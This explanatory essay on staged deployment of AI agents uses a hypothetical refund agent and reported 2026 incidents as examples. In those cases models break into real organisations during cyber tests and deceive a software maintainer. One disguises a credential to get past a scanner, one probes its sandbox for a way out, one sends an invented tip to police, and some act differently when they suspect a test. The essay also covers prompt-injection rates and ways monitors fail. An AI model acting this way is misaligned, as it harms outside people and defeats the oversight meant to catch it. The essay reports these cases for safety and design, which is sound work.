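In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its own tests had led to break-ins at three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the organisations' systems. The exercises in those runs required Claude to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the exercises.

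The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic described the incidents at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends.

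In September Anthropic revised that view, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they said they believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the original run, adding evidence that the targets were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. A tester who had seen only the original run might have concluded that this model would reliably stop.

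Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its first search left out some transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise across seven models in July 2026. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

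Part of the cause was a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also went beyond their limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

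The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. This breaks the 3/n rule's assumption that runs are independent. The refund agent's tests would have the same problem if one run left a note on a customer's record and the next run acted on it. Testers can prevent this by resetting the sandbox after every run.

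Faulty isolation also occurred outside Anthropic's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports another case from Irregular, in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake. The made-up company in the exercise shared its name with a real website, and the models broke into that site.

A company testing write access should, above all, check that the agent can't affect real systems from the sandbox before giving it access. PocketOS lost its production database to an agent working in a test environment. The support company should give its sandbox a payment credential that the real provider rejects and a mail server that delivers nothing. An engineer should then try to send a refund and an email from the sandbox to outside accounts and confirm that neither arrives.

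Someone also has to watch the tests while they run. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days before the discovery. AISI had no monitoring designed for the exercise, so the activity was caught by general security monitoring. AISI is now adding live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

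Turning off internet access is an important precaution, but it doesn't prevent other mistakes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI exercise without internet access, in which a configuration error gave the models more access inside the practice network than AISI had intended. Nobody outside was at risk this time, but the results measured what the models could do from an easier starting point than AISI had planned.

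### Staying within scope, with and without safeguards

Developers and testers have since built tests based on these incidents. OpenAI based one on a July incident in which its agents escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

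By contrast, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in an AISI simulation, Astra completed attacks on simulated software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on other simulated targets.

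The tests counted different things, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI recorded whether a model went beyond its target, while AISI's percentages are for completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model might try just as often and fail. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activities in general at a higher rate than the older models.

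A company should report the number of runs alongside a score of 0%, because no failures in 100 independent cases is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%. For the refund agent, it should use several tests of scope written by different people, and investigate any disagreement between the results before averaging them.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement only if the agent then waits for a real answer. In the support company's approval stage, the tool server should hold each refund until it has a record of the clerk's consent, and an out-of-office reply should not count as consent.

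AISI tested the model without one of its main protections, so the percentages don't estimate what an ordinary customer would encounter. They show how much depends on OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block the behaviour AISI saw. If the refund agent proposes a wrong refund once in 100 complaints and a filter catches 90% of those, one in 1,000 gets through. That meets the company's limit, but if the filter breaks, wrong refunds become ten times as common.

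The company therefore needs to test both the agent without its safeguards and the complete system, which has to meet the limit. The result for the agent alone shows how quickly the company would have to react if a safeguard failed. It also helps the company judge any later proposal to loosen the filter because it blocks too many legitimate refunds.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the filter catches every kind of mistake equally well, which Anthropic's September assessment gives reason to doubt. When Anthropic tested monitors on the earlier incidents, new ones that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers from a released model would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.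 A refund filter that reads the agent's explanation could similarly accept a wrong refund if the agent argues for it well. Checking the refund amount against the original payment doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Whether an agent can tell a test from real use

All of these tests are less useful if an agent behaves differently when it recognises one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models records of real coding work at AISI and of similar tasks run in a simulated environment, and asked which records came from a test. Accuracy was close to chance, and the best model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

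The models did better on scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Across all the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Actual awareness may be higher, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they caution that a model might attempt it only when confident that it won't be caught. Newer models may also be better at spotting tests.

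An agent can recognize a test from its environment as well as from the task. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this.

For the refund agent, ordinary complaints are fairly easy to test realistically, particularly if they come from real customers. An unguarded payment account with a million dollars in it is more likely to look like a trap to the agent. The company most needs to know how the agent behaves in the situations that are hardest to make realistic. It can reduce this problem by basing its hostile and impossible cases on real complaints that went wrong, and by comparing the agent's choices in the sandbox with those it makes in a shadow run. A large difference between the two would suggest that the sandbox results are unreliable.

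Suspicion of a test can make an agent behave worse as well as better. Help Net Security reports that AISI considered awareness of the simulation to be the main limitation of its Astra results. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time, but they acted only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the 30% figure applies to the real world.

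In the original incidents, agents made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. A refund agent could do the same outside a hacking exercise, because live databases often contain customers called "Test User" and one-cent orders left over from when engineers set up the shop. If the agent concludes from these records that it is in a practice environment, it may be less careful with the next real account. The company can test for this by putting such records in the sandbox next to realistic ones and checking that the agent handles both with the same care.

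## Releasing to the developer's own staff first

A sandbox contains only the situations its makers thought of. Once an agent has passed its tests there, the developer can let employees use it for real work, which exposes it to situations nobody planned for. Employees are a convenient first group because the developer can question them, withdraw their access at short notice and compensate them for any losses.

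Suppose the support company employs 300 people, many of whom shop with the businesses it serves. In the staff release, the agent issues refunds on these employees' orders without waiting for a clerk. The money belongs to the businesses, so the company asks for their consent and agrees to repay any refunds the agent issues by mistake.

### Who takes part, and for how long

The company needs a list of named participants that includes sales and accounts staff as well as the engineers who built the agent. An engineer who knows that the agent handles split payments poorly may unintentionally word a complaint in a way that avoids the problem.

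The company also has to decide whether to include contractors. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that in April 2026 workers at a data-labelling contractor exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made public. They had unauthorised access for several weeks, including two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the problem from outside the company and says it ended the access within 90 minutes. The support company should therefore check who holds a working key, since more people may have one than are on the list of participants.

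The tool server can enforce the release's limits by accepting refunds only on participants' orders, capping them at $500 a day and refusing all deletions. The agent shouldn't be able to change these limits. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff use Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, but the model has no permission to manage access controls.

The staff release has to last long enough for mistakes to be noticed. If it starts on the first of the month and runs for six weeks, the accountants can reconcile the first month's refunds while the company is still watching the agent.

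Deciding how much use is enough is harder. If each employee asks for one refund a month, the agent will issue 300 a month. In that time, a fault affecting one refund in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault affecting one in 1,000 has only a 26% chance. Collecting the 3,000 clean refunds that the company's limit requires would take ten months.

The staff release is therefore a poor way to prove that wrong refunds are rare. It is better at finding kinds of failure that the tests left out, so the company should define "enough" staff use partly by the variety of cases. For example, it might require 20 partial refunds, 20 refunds on orders paid with two cards and 20 that take the agent more than a day. Finishing 1,000 five-minute tasks is little evidence of how an agent will behave on the fourth day of a single task. Employees can stage the rarer cases, but the company should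 count those separately because it chose how often they occur.

### Logs, alerts and the person who reads them

For each refund, the log should contain the agent's version, the complaint, every tool call and reply, the permissions in force, the agent's written reasoning and the resulting change in the database. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The company should also keep the log after the release ends, since it may learn only later what to look for.

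Anthropic had to go back through its logs in this way after its models broke into real organisations during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company was gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, when it found the transcripts its first search had missed. Its later, wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan had picked out, about 2% of the total. The support company has only 300 staff refunds to check, so it can read them all.

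Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. Clubic reports that a setting meant for Anthropic's internal use switched off its biological-weapons filters for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The same setting stopped the system from recording the filters' alerts, so the lack of alerts was no evidence that the platforms were free of misuse. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the almost 133 million exchanges affected, and people who checked what it flagged found no clearly worrying malicious use.

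The support company could guard against this by submitting a forbidden refund request every morning and checking that the alert arrives. It should also not give staff accounts looser settings for convenience, because the staff release would then test a different system from the one customers will get.

The alerts should go to a named person on duty who didn't build the agent, isn't waiting for a refund and can switch refunds off without asking anyone. If nobody is on duty at night, the agent shouldn't issue refunds at night.

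### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI published an account of a staff release that went wrong. The release involved a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, and the model soon behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured.

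Much of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox before it opened the unwanted pull request in the public contest. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The model also had conflicting instructions. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead of OpenAI's. A refund agent could make the same mistake if a shop's web page listed refunds as automatic while the company had put them on hold.

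In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. An automated scanner detected a credential and blocked it, so the model disguised the credential and got past the scanner. It said so openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

The pull request came from an internal evaluation, and the private solutions were on an evaluation's servers. Neither case shows how often the model misbehaved in employees' everyday work, but OpenAI paused internal access to the model in response.

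During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It reports that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as tasks got longer. Training the model to remember them made it follow them for longer. The refund agent might need the same training if a clerk tells it on Monday not to refund an order under investigation and it is still working on the case on Thursday.

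The other changes were a new monitor and better tools for employees to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

### Harm that lies in the sequence

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Suppose the tool server sends any refund above $50 to a clerk, and a customer asks for $120 back. The agent could issue three $40 refunds, each of which passes the check, and the clerk would never see the case.

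Ordinary software can catch this by keeping a running total for each order. Other sequences are harder to catch with a rule. The agent might add a note saying that a manager has approved a refund, read the note an hour later and issue the refund because of it. The agent is allowed to add notes, read them and issue approved refunds, so only someone who knows that it wrote the approval itself would see the problem.

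OpenAI's new monitor therefore checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

The drawback of leaving that decision to the user is that the user wants the task finished. For example, an employee waiting for a refund is the wrong person to decide whether the agent was too generous. At the support company, the person on duty should decide.

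Pausing a session also does not undo its earlier effects. If the monitor detects the pattern at the third $40 refund, the agent has already refunded $80. If the agent writes the false approval in one session and uses it in another a week later, a monitor that checks each session separately may miss the connection. The company can help by giving the monitor the agent's full history with each customer.

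To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed what it calls a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model started a second session with looser permissions than it needed. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and, for no good reason, began exploring its user's other live machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

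The low rating seems too lenient for the remaining example. Some of the model's processes were stuck, so it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on that machine. By luck, the command timed out before it could take effect, and little harm resulted. The support company would learn more by grading such near misses on what would have happened if the command had worked.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of replays, the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught or the number of false alarms. "Considerably more" could mean 60% instead of 20%, or 95% instead of 60%. The safeguards evidently raised some false alarms, because OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

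False alarms can overwhelm the person reading the alerts. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the wrong ones but also stops 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 refunds a month, it would catch 90 wrong ones and stop 1,998 good ones, so about 96% of its alerts would be false. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 174 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Someone who sees 22 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alerts unread. The staff release would produce only about six alerts a month, enough for a rough guess at the false-alarm rate before the company decides how many people to hire.

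After the replay, OpenAI restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Those weeks of new activity add useful evidence, since a replay covers only situations that had already gone wrong. The result would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had said how much its employees used the model.

### How Anthropic monitors its internal agents

Anthropic also released Mythos Preview to its staff before releasing it to a small group of customers. In its April 2026 report on the model, Anthropic writes that employees used it for research, security and training other models, sometimes with little human involvement. The company acknowledges that it can't rely on limited permissions alone, because the model has the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions covered in the report.

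The report therefore estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt such an action and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Monitoring mainly reduces the second likelihood. Anthropic divides its measures into those that review an agent's work afterwards and those that can block it:

- Afterwards, automated monitors go through records of what the agents did, and Anthropic has a process for responding to incidents.
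- Before an action takes effect, sandboxes and blocking classifiers restrict what agents can do, and AI-assisted reviews check proposed changes to code.

Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 also counts informal monitoring, meaning what employees notice during ordinary use, as a safeguard. An employee who knows what the task was meant to achieve can spot a strange result that an automated monitor would not flag.

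Reviewing work afterwards helps mainly with changes that Anthropic can reverse, such as a bad edit to its code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and claims that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from either. The report also describes a review that takes place before even internal deployment.

The monitoring has had gaps. In April Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report includes an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one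 of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and got past existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks this would be very hard for current models.

Outsiders have had limited ability to check the reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). That access should help METR compare what Anthropic writes about its monitoring with what it does.

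Anthropic's reports also address a different danger from the one that most concerns the support company. The April report covers actions that go against Anthropic's intentions for the model. It leaves out honest mistakes, such as a refund agent misreading a decimal point, which also lose the business money.

### When the staff release itself waits

Staff use can be more than a brief trial. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to offer it to customers. In such cases, the developer can't wait for a public launch to apply the stricter safeguards, because there may not be one.

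In autumn 2026 Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one of its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The word "full" suggests that some employees may already have had access. The article gives neither the model's name nor the length of the delay. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident caused a separate delay in training the company's next model, but this doesn't explain why the internal deployment was late.

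Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly". An AI developer that keeps a model from its staff loses the model's help in building the next one, as well as sales. Anthropic has separately adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may do that work.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has proposed a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before deploying a frontier model internally, and allowing regulators to block the deployment. Under such a law, a developer could no longer treat a release to its own staff as a private matter.

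### Where staff use misleads

Employees tend to know the product, describe problems clearly and have little reason to cheat their employer. The refund agent would receive few fraudulent claims from them but many from customers. It might therefore look good at detecting fraud during the staff release only because there was almost none.

Employees also do things that customers don't, such as attacking the system on purpose to test it. When Anthropic searched the exchanges affected by its eleven-month gap, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them. According to Clubic, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate tests of the system's limits, which leaves 62, or about 5%, from other sources. An alert rate measured among staff may therefore be far too high or too low for customers.

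Some employees may hesitate to report faults in a product that their employer is keen to sell. Others take their worries to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Their fears are a reason to ask the people who have used the unreleased models, though they don't establish what those models would do. The support company could let participants report problems to the person who reads the alerts, without going through the manager responsible for launching the agent.

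A small group of users isn't necessarily low-risk either. An agent working for one business can reach only that business's records, while an agent using an employee's account may be able to reach the records of all 400 businesses. AI developers have a more serious version of this problem. The dangers Anthropic considers include agents planting weaknesses in its code, corrupting the training data of future models and undermining safety research. In August it claimed that, for the kinds of misalignment it was considering, its own use was more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm. For the staff release, the support company should give the agent a separate key that opens only the participants' records.

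An agent that only employees use can still affect strangers. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create and run examples of interacting with web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the page's form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. Anthropic says the message ended up as spam and never reached the investigation. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions, but not submitting forms.

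Anthropic responded by restricting internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. For the staff release, the support company could set its mail server to deliver the agent's messages only to participants, and set its network rules to allow connections only to the systems the agent needs. A short list of permitted destinations would probably have stopped the police tip without anyone having to foresee it, whereas a list of forbidden actions stops only what someone thought to include.

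## Widening the release customer by customer

Employees' orders can't show how the agent handles a dishonest shopper or an odd returns policy, so the support company next turns on refunds for a few of its 400 business customers. It has to decide which businesses go first and how long to watch them, and it needs a way to stop refunds at one business without stopping them at the others.

### Choosing the first customers

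Volunteers are the easiest customers to start with because they have agreed to the risk and are more likely to report a strange refund than to cancel their contract over it. Anthropic began this way in August 2025 with a browser agent that clicks, types and fills in forms using a person's own logins. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a pilot for 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist. The company wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It also blocked the agent from some kinds of sites, including financial services.

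Anthropic had good reason to be careful. In 123 test cases, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, the agent followed instructions in an email posing as a security notice and deleted the user's emails without asking first.

A year later, Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on a paid plan and let it act without approval for each step. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the attacks in the pilot-era test no longer succeeded against three recent models, so the company replaced them with stronger ones from professional attackers. The new attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

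The 11.2% and 0.3% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the improvement. Both are also laboratory results. Neither announcement reports how often the agent harmed one of the 1,000 volunteers, which a pilot is best suited to measure.

Customers who volunteer for an early release may make an agent look better than it is. A business that offers to try a refund agent probably has tidy records and someone on staff who likes new software. Starting with low-risk accounts has a similar drawback. A shop that sells $15 phone cases will lose little if the agent makes mistakes, but its refunds won't show how the agent handles a $3,000 bicycle bought on credit. A random share of all customers would be more representative, but it would impose the risk on businesses that never agreed to it.

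The company can combine the three. It invites all 400 businesses, leaves out those for which one wrong refund would be serious, and sorts the remaining volunteers by integration (the software that connects a business's shop and payment systems to the agent). Then it draws businesses at random from within each integration. The volunteers it doesn't draw serve as the control, so differences in keenness can't explain a difference in results. Sorting matters because the first draw is small. If 40 of the 400 businesses use a particular integration, a random draw of four from the whole list will include none of them about two times in three.

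### Wider access for vetted customers

Developers sometimes choose customers by how much they trust them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. In effect, Anthropic places a hold on most customers and lifts it for a few, separately for each field. When it released the models in September 2026, vetted biologists could already apply, but the equivalent programme for security teams had not yet started.

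Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company expanded the vetted group to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and later opened applications to security teams and life scientists. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made broader access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

A trial with vetted customers is a poor test of how the public will use a model. The main worry with these models is misuse, and Anthropic would learn little about what a criminal would do with the same access from years of good behaviour by hospital security teams. So Anthropic has kept the blocks for the public and tried to make them more precise. It tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Help Net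 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are equally robust, but the drop in blocks doesn't confirm this, because a more lenient filter would also block less.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it, so the customer still gets some help. Similarly, when the support company's agent isn't allowed to issue a refund, it could draft one for a clerk. The company would have to make sure that the fallback can't issue refunds either.

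Tiers also fail if a customer can avoid them by buying the model elsewhere. Anthropic has put Fable 5.1 in a category called Covered Models. According to Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026), the category's rules on access, data retention and safety review apply wherever the model is sold.

### Keeping each customer in one group

A business should stay in its group until the trial ends. If a shoe shop leaves the canary after two weeks, clerks have to deal with the agent's notes and half-finished refunds, and accountants may later blame a clerk for a refund that the agent got wrong. Moving businesses can also bias the results. If the company removes every business that complains, the agent will look better than it is. A business whose refunds the company has frozen should therefore still count in the results.

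Published advice often splits rollouts by traffic instead of by customer, which causes problems when the agent has write access. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, for example, recommends starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic and promoting it only when its quality measures show no problems.

If the company sent a random 5% of messages to the new refund agent and the rest to the old one, which can only draft refunds, a six-message complaint would have a 26% chance of passing through both versions. The new version might issue a refund after the second message, and the old one might then draft another for a clerk to send. If each refund request were also routed at random, a business with 250 refunds a month would have about three chances in a million of avoiding the new version all month. All 400 businesses would be in the canary, leaving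 the company no untouched group for comparison.

Splitting by message would sooner reveal a fault that affects only a few businesses, because it spreads the new version's refunds over every business. But the company can get most of that benefit from a shadow run across all 400 businesses.

### What a small canary can miss

With four businesses in the canary, the agent issues about 1,000 refunds in a month. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong refund that month is

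1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The canary would miss the fault 37% of the time, even if someone checked every refund. Twelve businesses would issue 3,000 refunds in a month, which by the 3/n rule would raise the chance of seeing an error to 95%.

But errors tend to cluster within customers. One shop may price its goods in yen, which have no cents, and the agent may misread many of its refunds while making no such mistake anywhere else. Statisticians measure this with the intra-customer correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two refunds from the same business are no more alike than two from different businesses, and 1 if a business's refunds are either all right or all wrong. The design effect, D, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured error rate. With m refunds from each business,

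D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.02 and each business has 250 refunds, D = 1 + 249 × 0.02, or about 6. The 1,000 refunds therefore measure the error rate about as precisely as 167 independent refunds would.

The chance of seeing any error depends on how error rates vary between businesses. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, the chance falls from 63% to about 30%. In a given month, only about one business in twelve would have a wrong refund, but those businesses would average three each, so a canary of four businesses can easily include none of them.

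The table compares five canaries under these assumptions.

| Canary | Refunds issued | Equivalent number of independent refunds | Chance of at least one wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 businesses for one month | 1,000 | 167 | 30% |
| 4 businesses for three months | 3,000 | 188 | 42% |
| 12 businesses for one month | 3,000 | 502 | 66% |
| 40 businesses, 25 refunds each | 1,000 | 676 | 56% |
| 34 businesses for one month | 8,500 | 1,421 | 95% |

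Keeping the same four businesses for longer adds little precision, because their refunds can never provide more information than 4/ρ, or 200, independent refunds. Adding businesses helps much more, as does capping the number of refunds the agent handles at each one and sending the rest to a clerk. The cap spreads 1,000 refunds over 40 businesses without raising the expected number of wrong refunds above one.

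Time still matters because wrong refunds surface only when the accountants reconcile the month. A reasonable plan would be to release the agent to four businesses for two weeks to catch gross faults, then to at least 34 for six weeks, chosen so that the group covers every common integration. A very large business should wait for a later group, because its refunds would dominate the results.

The value of 0.02 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.1, the original 1,000 refunds would count as only 39 independent ones. The company can estimate the true figure from the shadow run by checking how unevenly the agent's mistakes fall across the 400 businesses. It should keep breaking down results by business once refunds are live, because an average over all businesses could hide one shop where every tenth refund is wrong. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms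 for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a breakdown for speed, with measurements for each tenant and a comparison of each release with the last.

Four businesses together delete only about 20 accounts a month, far too few to test the limit on wrong deletions. Deletions should therefore stay under human approval while the refund capability is released to more customers.

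### Freezing one action for one customer

Three weeks into the canary, the shoe shop finds that the agent has been refunding the delivery charge on every return, against the shop's policy. The company wants to stop the agent's refunds there immediately but let it keep writing notes and emails for the shop and issuing refunds for everyone else.

To widen the release customer by customer, the tool server needs a switch for each of the five write actions at each business, or 2,000 in all. It also needs a switch for each action on each integration, and one for each action across the whole service. A refund should go ahead only if every switch that applies to it is on.

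Ordinary permission systems don't always work this way. According to *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), a guide to user roles in OpenAI's ChatGPT for universities, a person with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, and a rule that allows an action overrides one that denies it. So if an administrator denies an action in one role, another role may still permit it.

A rollback can accidentally undo a freeze. AWS advises teams to designate a known good version as a baseline, to be able to restore it in under five minutes, and to rehearse this every quarter. The baseline is a better target than the previous version, which may have gone live an hour ago. But AWS's versions include the agent's tool permissions as well as its prompts, so restoring a baseline saved before the freeze could switch the shoe shop's refunds back on. The freeze switches should therefore sit outside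 the versioned settings, where a rollback can't change them.

The tool server also needs a rule for when it can't read a switch, perhaps because the switch database is down. In that case it should refuse refunds, deletions and subscription changes. It should also treat a missing entry, such as one for a business that signed up yesterday, as off. To keep working through short interruptions, the server could cache the last setting for one minute. A freeze might then take a minute to reach the server, and at full volume the agent would issue about two refunds across the whole service in that time.

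The agent will be partway through some of the shop's complaints when the freeze begins. If a task is killed after the payment has gone out but before the agent has recorded it, a clerk may pay the shopper again. When a refund has already reached the payment provider, the server should let it finish, make sure it is recorded, and refuse the next one. The clerk then gets the complaint with a list of what the agent has done and promised. The company should also look for long tasks, since an agent that is only reading now may try to issue a refund days later.

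Refunds waiting in the queue need different treatment. Deleting them would be unfair to shoppers who are owed money, so the server should hold them. It should not release them automatically when the freeze ends, because a clerk may have paid some of those shoppers in the meantime. Each refund needs a new decision based on the current record, and any approval a clerk gave before the freeze should no longer count.

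Other systems may depend on the frozen action. For example, the shop's stock system might put returned shoes back on sale only after the agent issues the refund. AWS recommends having an emergency switch for terminating agents and checking what depends on an agent before using the switch. For a freeze, the company should list the dependent systems in advance, so that nobody has to do it while wrong refunds are going out.

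The shop should hear about the freeze within minutes. The notice should list the time refunds stopped, the past refunds that look wrong, the number of complaints waiting and who will handle them. At about eight refunds a day, one clerk can easily take over. The agent must also stop telling shoppers it can refund them.

Finally, an engineer uses test accounts to check that a refund fails at the shoe shop, that a note works there, and that a refund works at another business.

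### The customer's own switches

In this case the shop noticed the problem first, which will often happen because the money leaves its account. The shop should be able to turn off its refunds at any hour without persuading the support company that something is wrong. Neither the shop nor the company should be able to lift a freeze set by the other.

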